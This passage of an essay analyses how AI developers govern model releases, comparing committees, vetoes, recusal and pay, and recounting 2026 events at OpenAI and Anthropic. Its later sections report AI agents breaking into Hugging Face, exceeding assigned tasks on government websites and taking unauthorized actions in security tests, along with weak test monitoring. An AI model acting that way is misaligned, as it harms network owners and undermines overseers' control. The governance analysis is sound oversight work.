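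If M belonged to Microsoft, an employee who thought the filters were inadequate would know whom to persuade. Giving the decision to a few senior people also makes it harder for them to blame a committee afterwards. But the framework does not require the board committee, which supervises the whole responsible AI program, to approve a particular launch. The phrase "or their delegates" also does not exclude a delegate who wants M to ship on time.

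Microsoft revised the framework a year later. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft credits internal and external experts with helping it choose which capabilities to track. Outsiders therefore have some influence on the rules, but only as advisers. Microsoft has also taken part in a joint Deployment Safety Board for some of OpenAI's models.

Microsoft justifies this arrangement by arguing that its rules have to keep up with the technology. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company reworked its internal Responsible AI Standard so that the requirements could adapt more easily to new capabilities while applying consistently to models, platforms and applications. It also strengthened its pre-release reviews. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page describes a central process for verifying that teams have dealt with the risks before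 release.

A central review is a check on a product team, because M's head of product could not approve his own work. It also lets reviewers apply what they learned from the last model to the next one, which a board committee that meets a few times a year would find hard to do. But the reviewers and the product team ultimately work for the same chief executive, who might want M released on June 1.

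### Meta's leadership team and its Oversight Board

Under Meta's original Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, research and product teams assessed how much risk a model still posed after safeguards, with help from other reviewers as needed. A "leadership team" then decided whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards, or approve the model for development or release. The framework identified these decision-makers only by seniority, so an outsider could not tell whether they included a head of product who had promised the model to customers.

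In April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which the company calls "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It published the framework with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. Meta argues that protections have to keep pace as the models improve.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranks above the leadership team. He also chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors if they delayed M against his wishes, as the founder of M's developer could.

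Meta has given outsiders power in another area, content moderation. Its Oversight Board began hearing appeals about Facebook and Instagram posts in 2020. The members do not work for Meta, and a trust that Meta funded pays them. When the board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to respond to but can refuse.

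The board's charter limits this power to content on Meta's platforms, so it does not extend to AI models. If somebody used M to make a fake video of an election official and posted it on Facebook, the board could decide whether the video stayed up, but it could not rule on whether Meta should have released M or order better filters. Even on content, its binding power covers only individual cases, not the rules. In January 2025, Meta announced major changes to its moderation policies, and the board later complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure.

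Meta would have to do more than change the same board's charter for it to cover model releases. The board hears cases after someone has posted content, but a release decision has to come before the harm. Its members know about free expression and human rights, and they would need confidential test results and people who could interpret them. Still, the board shows that a company with a controlling founder can bind itself to outsiders' decisions and keep paying them when they rule against it. Meta could set up a different body for models on the same terms.

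### xAI's risk owners and numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs. xAI (2025) published a risk management framework in August covering two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control. It provided for "risk owners", employees who would each be responsible for reducing a particular type of risk. It did not identify a committee that would approve releases or anyone who could overrule a bad decision.

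The framework relied more on numbers. One of its limits was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. M would meet this limit because its filters miss four harmful requests in a hundred, but it would fail if they missed six, even if the chief executive wanted to launch it.

A fixed limit is quick to apply and hard to dispute two days before a launch, but it gives more power to the people who choose the limit and write the test. M's engineers could get from six failures to four by replacing a few difficult requests with easy ones, and a risk owner who reported to the head of product might not object. Under the framework, xAI "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures it describes, which also left managers free to use others.

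xAI (2025) issued a new framework in December to comply with California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish how they govern these risks. Another version took effect in June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) argues that the range of possible uses is so large, and growing so fast, that it is difficult to anticipate them all. That is a fair reason for revising the rules often. It also makes it more important to know who approves each revision.

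Former OpenAI employees raised some of these concerns in a letter about SpaceX. They urged SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, since it had agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan. Hedley, who spoke to WIRED about the letter, believes xAI has the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among the leading developers. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond. Hedley's ranking is a critic's judgment, but the request for a governance plan is reasonable because xAI's first framework assigned responsibility for risks but not for the decision to launch.

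### The four companies compared

The entries for Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which the companies have since revised. The entries for Google come from its 2026 documents.

| Question | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the rules? | Unnamed governance bodies review changes | The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes before adoption | Management; no separate body named | Management; no separate body named |
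| Who decides on a release? | DeepMind's Launch Review forum, whose members are not listed | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | A "leadership team" of senior managers | Nobody named; risk owners are responsible for particular dangers |
| Who can override the decision? | Nobody named; Alphabet's board has general authority | Nobody named; Microsoft's board has general authority | Nobody named; the board has general authority, but Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes | Nobody named; xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Musk runs |
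| Does anyone outside management vote on releases? | No such vote described; outside evaluators supply evidence | No such vote described; outside experts advise on which risks to track | No such vote described; the Oversight Board rules only on content | No such vote described |

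## Votes, vetoes, recusal and pay

A company has several alternatives to giving executives a full vote or excluding them. Besides letting them attend without a vote or requiring recusal, it can count their votes only when they favor more caution, give a safety officer a veto, or make a rule harder to weaken than to strengthen. These tools affect how often a committee stops a dangerous model, and most also affect how often it delays a harmless one.

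### An illustration with five seats

This example compares the designs using invented numbers. Suppose M is unsafe and a five-seat committee must decide whether to launch it. The committee blocks M only if a majority of the voting members vote to block it. Members vote independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A well-briefed outsider has a 0.7 probability of voting correctly.

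Five well-briefed outsiders block M 84% of the time. The chance that exactly three of them are right is 0.309, the chance that exactly four are right is 0.360, and the chance that all five are right is 0.168. These add up to 0.837.

If the company excludes its executives and nobody else explains M to the outsiders, each outsider might have only a 55% chance of being right. Five of them would then block M 59% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

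The company could instead give two of the seats to executives who attend but don't vote. If the executives keep the other three members well briefed, the committee blocks M 78% of the time. A committee of poorly briefed outsiders would need about sixty members to do as well.

Giving the two executives a vote could make the committee much better or much worse. They know M well, so suppose each has a 90% chance of being right when voting candidly. The committee then blocks M 93% of the time. But if both always vote for release, the committee blocks M only when all three outsiders vote against it, which happens 34% of the time.

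Let q be the chance that both executives vote their own interest, and assume that otherwise both are candid. The committee then blocks M with probability 0.93(1 − q) + 0.34q, which exceeds the 78% for attendance without a vote only if q is below about 25%. A q that low is a generous assumption when M's chief executive votes on the launch, because she has a bonus and a public promise that depend on June 1. It is more plausible when she votes on testing rules for a model that nobody has built yet.

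A committee can also wrongly block a safe model. The table assumes that members are as good at recognizing a safe model as an unsafe one.

| Who votes | Blocks an unsafe model | Blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Five well-briefed outsiders | 84% | 16% |
| Five poorly briefed outsiders | 59% | 41% |
| Three well-briefed outsiders, with executives attending | 78% | 22% |
| The same three and two candid executives | 93% | 7% |
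| The same three and two executives who always vote for release | 34% | 3% |

Executives who approve everything rarely delay a safe model. If half the models are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one, giving executives a vote is better than only letting them attend as long as q is below about 54%. If releasing an unsafe model is twenty-five times as bad, the limit falls to about 26%.

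Real members read the same papers and listen to one another, so their judgments aren't independent. Suppose that half the time all the outsiders follow the managers' summary and reach the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. Five well-briefed outsiders then block M 77% of the time instead of 84%, and even a hundred would block it only 85% of the time. A second source of information would probably help such a committee more than a sixth member. The 25% limit on q stays the same, because two executives can't change the result when three outsiders agree.

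### Attendance and private sessions

An executive who attends without a vote can answer questions and correct mistakes. If a director wrongly believes that M's filters work only in English, the head of product can correct him at once. But an expert's advice becomes less informative as her bias grows, and an executive's presence can silence the people who work for her. If her presence lowers each outsider's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.6, the three outsiders block M only 65% of the time.

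Committees usually limit executives' influence by holding private sessions. The committee hears from the executives, asks them to leave, questions the head of testing alone, and then deliberates. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies' non-management directors to meet regularly without management.

If a committee meets in private only when a member asks, the request looks like an accusation, so members may avoid making it. Putting a private session on every agenda solves that problem. But the session does little good if it lasts ten minutes at the end of a long day, or if the chief executive later reads minutes of what the head of testing told the members.

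The chair usually influences the agenda and how long the committee spends on each item. According to the EBF, a European banking lobby, EU law prevents the chair of a bank's supervisory board from also being its chief executive, but not from having other executive functions. On that reading, a company could satisfy the same rule by making its president the chair, as Anthropic does with its board. To control its own agenda, a safety committee would need a stricter rule that prevents any operating executive from being chair.

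### Recusal from a single decision

If M's chief executive recuses herself from the launch decision, she has to miss the discussion as well as the vote, and she shouldn't lobby the members beforehand.

The weakest point is usually deciding whether a conflict exists. If the chief executive decides this herself, she may not see her promise to customers as a personal stake. An independent chair could decide instead, but somebody has to tell the chair about the promise. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for bank supervision, dealt with a similar problem among supervisors. Its guidelines require internal channels for reporting breaches of conflict-of-interest rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final report on guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities* (2026). M's sales staff could use such a channel to tell the chair about the promise.

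A company can also settle some conflicts in advance. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) includes an optional template for statements of individual roles and duties at banks. An AI developer could write similar statements for its executives and add the decisions that each must leave to others.

Recusal works best for occasional conflicts, such as when an outside director's own company wants early access to M. The chief executive, however, has a stake in nearly every launch. Recusing her each time would in effect exclude her from release decisions, and it would be simpler to write that exclusion into the committee's charter.

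Recusal can also leave too few voters. If one of M's three outside directors steps aside and it still takes two votes to block, the chance of stopping an unsafe M falls from 78% to 49%. If a single vote is enough, the chance rises to 91%, but the two remaining directors would also block a safe M 51% of the time. A charter can avoid both problems by naming a substitute in advance.

### Votes and vetoes that work in one direction

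US rules on clinical research already contain a one-way veto. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects study participants, must approve the research. Officials of the hospital or university may then reject a study that the board approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB", according to the federal regulation (eCFR, *Review by institution*). The board must also have the power to suspend or end its approval if a study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants, as the US health department (HHS) notes in *Inadequate IRB records*.

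Under a similar rule, M's chief executive could hold M back after the safety committee had approved it, but she couldn't launch it without the committee's approval. The committee would also keep its power after June 1, so it could withdraw its approval if somebody found a way around the filters in August.

A developer can apply the same idea to the committee's own votes by counting the two executives' votes only when they vote to block M. The committee would then block M if two of the three outsiders wanted to, or if one outsider and both executives did. It would block an unsafe M 94% of the time if the executives were candid. If they always wanted to release M, it would do so 78% of the time, the same as if they attended without a vote. The company therefore doesn't have to guess how candid they'll be.

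The drawback of one-way votes is that the committee blocks a safe model 22% of the time. Candid executives with full votes would cut that to 7%, because they could outvote two mistaken outsiders. One-way votes are therefore a better fit for models whose failure could kill many people than for ordinary product updates.

When the committee votes on rules rather than launches, people may disagree about which changes are stricter. For example, M's executives might propose replacing the twenty unguarded practice networks with five that live security staff defend. The new test would be more realistic, but it would provide fewer chances to see what M can do. If executives can vote only for stricter rules, someone else has to decide whether this change counts as stricter. The outside members could decide, and treat any change that is stricter in some ways and looser in others as a weakening until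 they have evidence that it isn't.

A vote for caution can also be selfish. The head of another product might vote to block M because he wants its computing capacity for his own project. The company can tolerate some selfish votes if a block still requires at least one outsider's vote.

### A safety officer's veto

A committee of part-time directors may take days to meet, while a full-time safety officer can stop a launch in an hour. She may also know the model as well as the executives do. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, and the model launches only if neither she nor the three outside directors object. Together they would stop an unsafe model 98% of the time, but they would also stop a safe one 29% of the time, because either the officer or the directors can block it by mistake.

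Allowing an appeal could reduce those delays. The officer's veto might last fourteen days, after which the outside directors would have to confirm it or let M launch. The chief executive could present her case to them but couldn't lift the veto herself.

The officer also needs protection from the people whose plans she can stop. If the chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her, she may never use the veto, and the chance of stopping an unsafe M falls back to 78%. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve deployments, is also an employee. The arrangement would be stronger if only the outside directors could appoint the officer, set her pay or remove her.

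### Supermajorities and written reasons

A company can make its safety framework harder to weaken by requiring a supermajority, which is more votes than a simple majority. Suppose a company has a seven-member board. Two members are executives who always vote to weaken the rules, and each of the other five independently has a 70% chance of judging a proposed change correctly. Requiring five votes instead of four cuts the chance that a harmful weakening passes from 47% to 16%, but it also cuts the chance that a useful one passes from 97% to 84%.

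The rule can also preserve mistakes. If M's developer learns that its practice networks are useless, two stubborn directors and one absent colleague could still keep the test in place. Managers might then get around the test by granting exceptions or reinterpreting a threshold, so the same voting rule should apply to those decisions.

A company can require the consent of a second body instead of more votes from the first. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines or the charter article that states its mission. It also needs approval for other charter or bylaw changes that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Foundation's special shares. That last clause wouldn't cover a change that strengthened those shares.

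The memorandum doesn't list changes to the Preparedness Framework among those that need this approval, although the safety committee's separate approval right may cover them. A developer could remove the doubt by requiring the committee's written consent for any change that raises a danger threshold or weakens a safeguard.

Written reasons are useful when one person or body overrules another. If M's chief executive rejected her specialists' advice to wait, she would have to write that she accepted four failures in every hundred harmful requests, and explain why another month of work wasn't worth the delay. The specialists could add a reply. If M later caused harm, investigators could compare her reasons with what she knew at the time.

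The executive should have to finish the written reasons for her decision before the launch, because it is easy to find good reasons afterwards. Even then, lawyers might give her a standard paragraph about balancing risks and benefits. Requiring her to name the evidence she relied on and the strongest argument against her decision would make such a paragraph harder to use.

OpenAI now requires more written argument from its staff. In November 2026, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. But it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording does not specify which decisions the group sees, and a duty to explain overriding the group has no effect if nobody asks for its advice.

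Outsiders rarely see any of these reasons. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to disclose very much. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to report when its safety committee has required safeguards or delayed a model, and how directors handled conflicts between their duties to the Foundation and to the company. A company could publish such a record with attack details removed.

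### Shares, bonuses and salaries

Counting seats can make a committee look more independent than it is. M's safety committee has three outside directors and no executives, but its members could still depend on the company for money, information or their next job.

Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nearly $18 million in 2025, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’ to promote public good* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026). An executive's shares may matter even more to her than her salary, because one successful product can greatly change their value.

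One remedy is to separate votes from money, as Anthropic's trust does. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' special share has no "economic rights" either, but the founders still have a conflict because they also own ordinary shares.

M's developer could pay its outside directors a fixed cash fee, with no shares or options, whether M launches in June or July. It could remove launch dates and early sales from the bonus targets of executives who take part in safety decisions. It could also hold back part of each of these executives' bonuses for several years and cancel it if they had hidden a serious problem. Deferred pay works only if someone discovers the problem before the money is due.

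The employees who test models often own shares too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, still owned stock in OpenAI, a former employer. When a Stanford professor asked why he hadn't given it up, he answered "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

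So owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily stop people from criticizing it. While he owned part of OpenAI, Coxon accused it of acting irresponsibly. But neither he nor Thomas was voting on a launch at the time, and someone with doubts about M might speak less freely than someone convinced that humanity is in danger.

The timing of a stock award can matter as much as its size. NDTV reports that Anthropic employees must stay six months to receive their stock, and that Coxon left after four. If M's head of testing were in her fifth month under a similar plan, she would have a strong reason to avoid a quarrel until she received her stock. The company could still give employees the stock they were about to receive if it dismisses them after they report a safety concern.

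### Appointment and removal

A table of who has a vote doesn't show who chose the members or who can remove them. Who chose them matters because people tend to pick colleagues who share their views.

Wang and colleagues report that Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three board seats that Anthropic's trust doesn't control. The trustees therefore couldn't remove Dario, the chief executive, from the board themselves, though they could appoint directors willing to overrule him.

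A safety committee's charter could give each member a single fixed term, so that nobody has to please management to be reappointed. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might face that pressure. The charter could also allow removal only for misconduct or neglect, with someone outside management judging the evidence.

Secure terms also protect members who turn out to be bad at the job. A single term of four or five years limits that problem and still gives members time to learn how the company tests its models. If the terms end in different years, a chief executive or founder can't replace the whole committee at once.

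### Budget, staff and legal advice

Outside directors can't check much without help. If M's three directors want to repeat the hacking tests on guarded networks, they need engineers, computers and access to the model. When the head of product controls these, he can delay the work by claiming that his staff are busy.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General has a useful model for this, although it applies to the state's own review of major transactions. The attorney general can hire experts "in his/her sole discretion", and the Foundation has to repay the actual, reasonable and direct costs. M's safety committee could have the same right to choose engineers and have the company pay for them.

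The word "reasonable" could still cause an argument over every invoice, so a fixed annual budget might be better for routine work. The clause that lets the OpenAI Foundation's board settle disputes about its own staff and resources is stronger. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific numbers for the support it gives the safety committee, so outsiders can track them from year to year.

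M's directors might ask the company's general counsel whether they can halt the launch, but the general counsel works for the chief executive. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. In September 2026 the group also pointed out that the Foundation still had no chief executive of its own, which it thought probably made oversight harder.

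### The briefing

In the voting example, a bad last-minute summary of M from the managers might reduce each member's probability of being right from 0.7 to 0.55. A company with five independent directors can lose most of the benefit of having them this way.

The California memorandum has a remedy that would work well for a safety committee. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before certain changes, and the notice must contain all material facts. If it doesn't, it "is incomplete and not deemed filed."

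Under the same rule, M's managers would have to deliver a complete file by May 11 to launch on June 1. If they left out the three hints that the testers gave, the 21 days wouldn't start until they added them, so they would lose time by hiding information. The committee's chair should decide whether the file is complete, because the managers would otherwise be judging their own work.

Managers could respond by sending ten thousand pages of logs. Somebody would still have to summarize them, and a tester or internal auditor who doesn't report to the head of product would be a better choice than the head's deputy. Any specialist who disagrees with the summary could attach a page that managers couldn't edit.

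A good file is also of limited use if the committee can't understand it. HHS's collection includes a finding that the members present at one review board's meetings lacked the background and expertise to review the research before them. M's committee could avoid this by voting on a hacking risk only when at least one member with security testing experience is present.

### Outside investments and the next job

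Outside investments can bias a committee toward releasing M or toward delaying it. An outside director may own no shares in M's developer but many in its chip supplier, in which case she would gain if M sold well. If she owned shares in the rival that plans to launch in July, she would gain from a delay.

The usual remedy is to disclose such investments before joining and sell the ones that matter. Broad funds that own hundreds of companies are a smaller problem. The company also needs a published standard, because otherwise a board can decide case by case that a colleague's investment is harmless. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard its commercial board uses and the names of the directors who meet it.

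Future jobs are harder to disclose, since a director may not know she wants one. The same concern applies to officials who test AI models for governments. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, AI companies were already facing criticism for hiring senior officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He is recused from OpenAI matters in his government work, which deals with the conflict between his two current jobs but wouldn't stop another official from going easy on a company that might hire her next year.

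M's developer could bar members of its safety committee from taking jobs, consulting work or investment from the company for two years after they leave the committee. The ban might also have to cover the company's main rivals, since a member could otherwise delay M to please a future employer. But very few people understand both AI models and security testing, and most of them earn their living in this industry. A long ban might leave the committee with retired executives and tenured professors, who would be hard to influence with jobs or money but might need more help reading the test logs.

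## What happened when safety and release plans collided

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most powerful models before either company released them. Its members worked for the two companies, so it was a management committee.

Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

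OpenAI's directors could have objected, but they didn't know about the test. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one.

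Hagey reports that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the safety board did not have to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. He attributed this to the legal department, but when Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

Murati gave a similar account under oath for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

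Murati's account is one side of the story, and she now runs a competing company. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But that case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati about the safety review.

The safety board could judge only the models that executives sent to it. OpenAI's 2025 framework closes part of this gap by letting the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decide whether an unclear case needs review, but somebody still has to tell the group that the model exists. M's developer could program its public servers to accept a new model only after the committee's chair has recorded an approval. This would prevent a product manager from skipping the review because they forgot about it or relied on a conversation with a lawyer.

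### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Three of its six members were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors needed one executive's support for a majority, and Sutskever gave it.

Sutskever also brought evidence, reportedly compiling 20 examples of Altman misleading OpenAI's executives, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman had also allegedly misled one director into believing that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

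Sutskever's part in the dismissal is a point in favor of seating executives on boards. He knew things that the outside directors did not, and he voted against his boss. But Brockman sided with Altman and resigned the same day. Within days, Sutskever changed his mind and signed a letter demanding that the board resign.

About 95% of the staff signed that letter. Some of the employees most worried about safety appear not to have signed, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on controlling future AI systems. Leike did, however, separately call on the board to resign. Altman was back four days after his dismissal. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him left.

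The directors had told the public that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them but had given few details. Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification. She testified in 2026 that Altman had told different people opposite things and had sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Although she shared the directors' complaint, she had wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart.

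An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, caused Altman's dismissal. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees could not give the investigators information confidentially, a serious weakness in a review of whether a chief executive misleads people.

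The dismissal is therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. But trust and safety are hard to separate when a chief executive may have misreported which products a safety board had approved. Directors can't do much with a power to halt releases if they can't rely on such reports.

The 2026 trial also added evidence about the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner says the directors learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had not been told about the release. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Even so, her account supports Toner's and is harder to reconcile with the claim by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers that nobody could have seen the launch as important.

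After Altman's return, Leike complained that his safety team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing capacity. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI shut the team down. Eight people known for their concern about safety left within a few months. A committee that votes only on launches would not have settled this dispute, because managers decide how to divide computing capacity long before a model is ready to release.

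### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The clearest reported conflict between safety and a launch date happened at OpenAI in 2026. Months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response to the warning. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages, reported this in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

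The executives knew of the danger, had the power to slow the tests and chose not to. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, and executives at a company of OpenAI's size receive many warnings about problems that never happen. But these executives gave the release schedule as their reason for not slowing the tests, and schedule pressure is what critics of executive control worry about.

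Five people told Reuters that other employee warnings about security had reached both OpenAI's executives and its board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). They described a shared store of code that let many employees read about projects unrelated to their work, and testing tools that researchers often changed without a thorough security check. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. Most of these complaints were about protecting secrets, so they don't establish that directors knew a model might escape from a test.

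Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. A rule that kept only the chief executive off a safety committee would therefore not exclude the executive whose decisions the committee most needed to question. M's developer would do better to exclude anyone who runs the work under review, whatever their title.

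Brockman also has commercial responsibilities. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. On November 12 he told a conference that companies' protection would be only as good as the frontier model they used. OpenAI presented two security products there, one that finds software flaws and one that prepares fixes, as BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) reported.

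These products could do a lot of good, and OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the repair tool, to customers it has approved. But the same abilities that make such a model worth buying make it dangerous. If M's developer sold M as a security tool, an executive who ran both the security department and the sales campaign would have reasons well beyond a bonus to favor a launch.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

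OpenAI slowed down after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In late September it suspended training of its newest models because its agents had behaved unpredictably on US government websites and gone beyond their assigned tasks, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

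OpenAI also became more cautious about releasing models. On September 3, two days after rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations. On September 28 it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

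The reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company. In a September podcast interview, Brockman said that "we" slowed several training runs and made painful changes to many processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He also said he leaves most decisions about research computing to the company's two research leaders. His account suggests that managers carried out the August pause and probably chose it.

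It doesn't rule out that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) played a part, since the committee can require safeguards during development as well as before a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had formally requested two delays, but that was before any of these events. The committee may have asked for the September pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Each would imply something very different about how well OpenAI's oversight works.

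Toner, who rarely praises OpenAI's management, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same report warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might not give themselves enough time. OpenAI's head of ethics and several other safety leaders had recently left.

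The pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes accept a costly delay. But much the same management had refused to slow its tests a few months earlier, when the warning came from two employees rather than a public attack. If M's chief executive delays M only after it has broken into somebody's network, the network's owners have already been harmed.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for trusting managers. OpenAI gave up a planned product because the researchers objected. But it did so after a summer of break-ins, when another bad release might have led to lawsuits or new laws. That gave the company good commercial reasons to be careful, and those reasons may fade once public attention does.

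M's chief executive can also move the launch from June to July without sitting on any safety committee. The 2026 pauses therefore provide little evidence about whether she should have a vote when the committee wants to launch in July and she still wants June.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September, when the company disclosed the pause. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that only OpenAI, among leading developers,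 had disclosed such a pause before Anthropic.

A few weeks later, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was improving so fast that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment with human intentions and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

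Anthropic made other changes along with the delay:

- It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
- It will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

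The current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not seem to have required the delay. Its two promises to hold back a model depend on what competitors have, while Amodei said the reason was a higher internal standard. He wrote that "we" had decided on it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions about developing models and share their reasoning with the board and the trust. Amodei's "we" could mean those two, the board or everyone together.

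The decision was a real concession, whoever made it. Amodei noted that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of any lead Anthropic had. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, though the company itself will judge whether it has.

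A six-week delay is still small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, which had access to the company's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which overstates its effect, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

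Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. On paper, this made him much richer, which complicates the usual assumption that executives who own shares gain from launching early. But one day's price is weak evidence. The essay announcing the delay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and investors may have welcomed that prospect more than the delay. They might also react differently to a third or fourth delay, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

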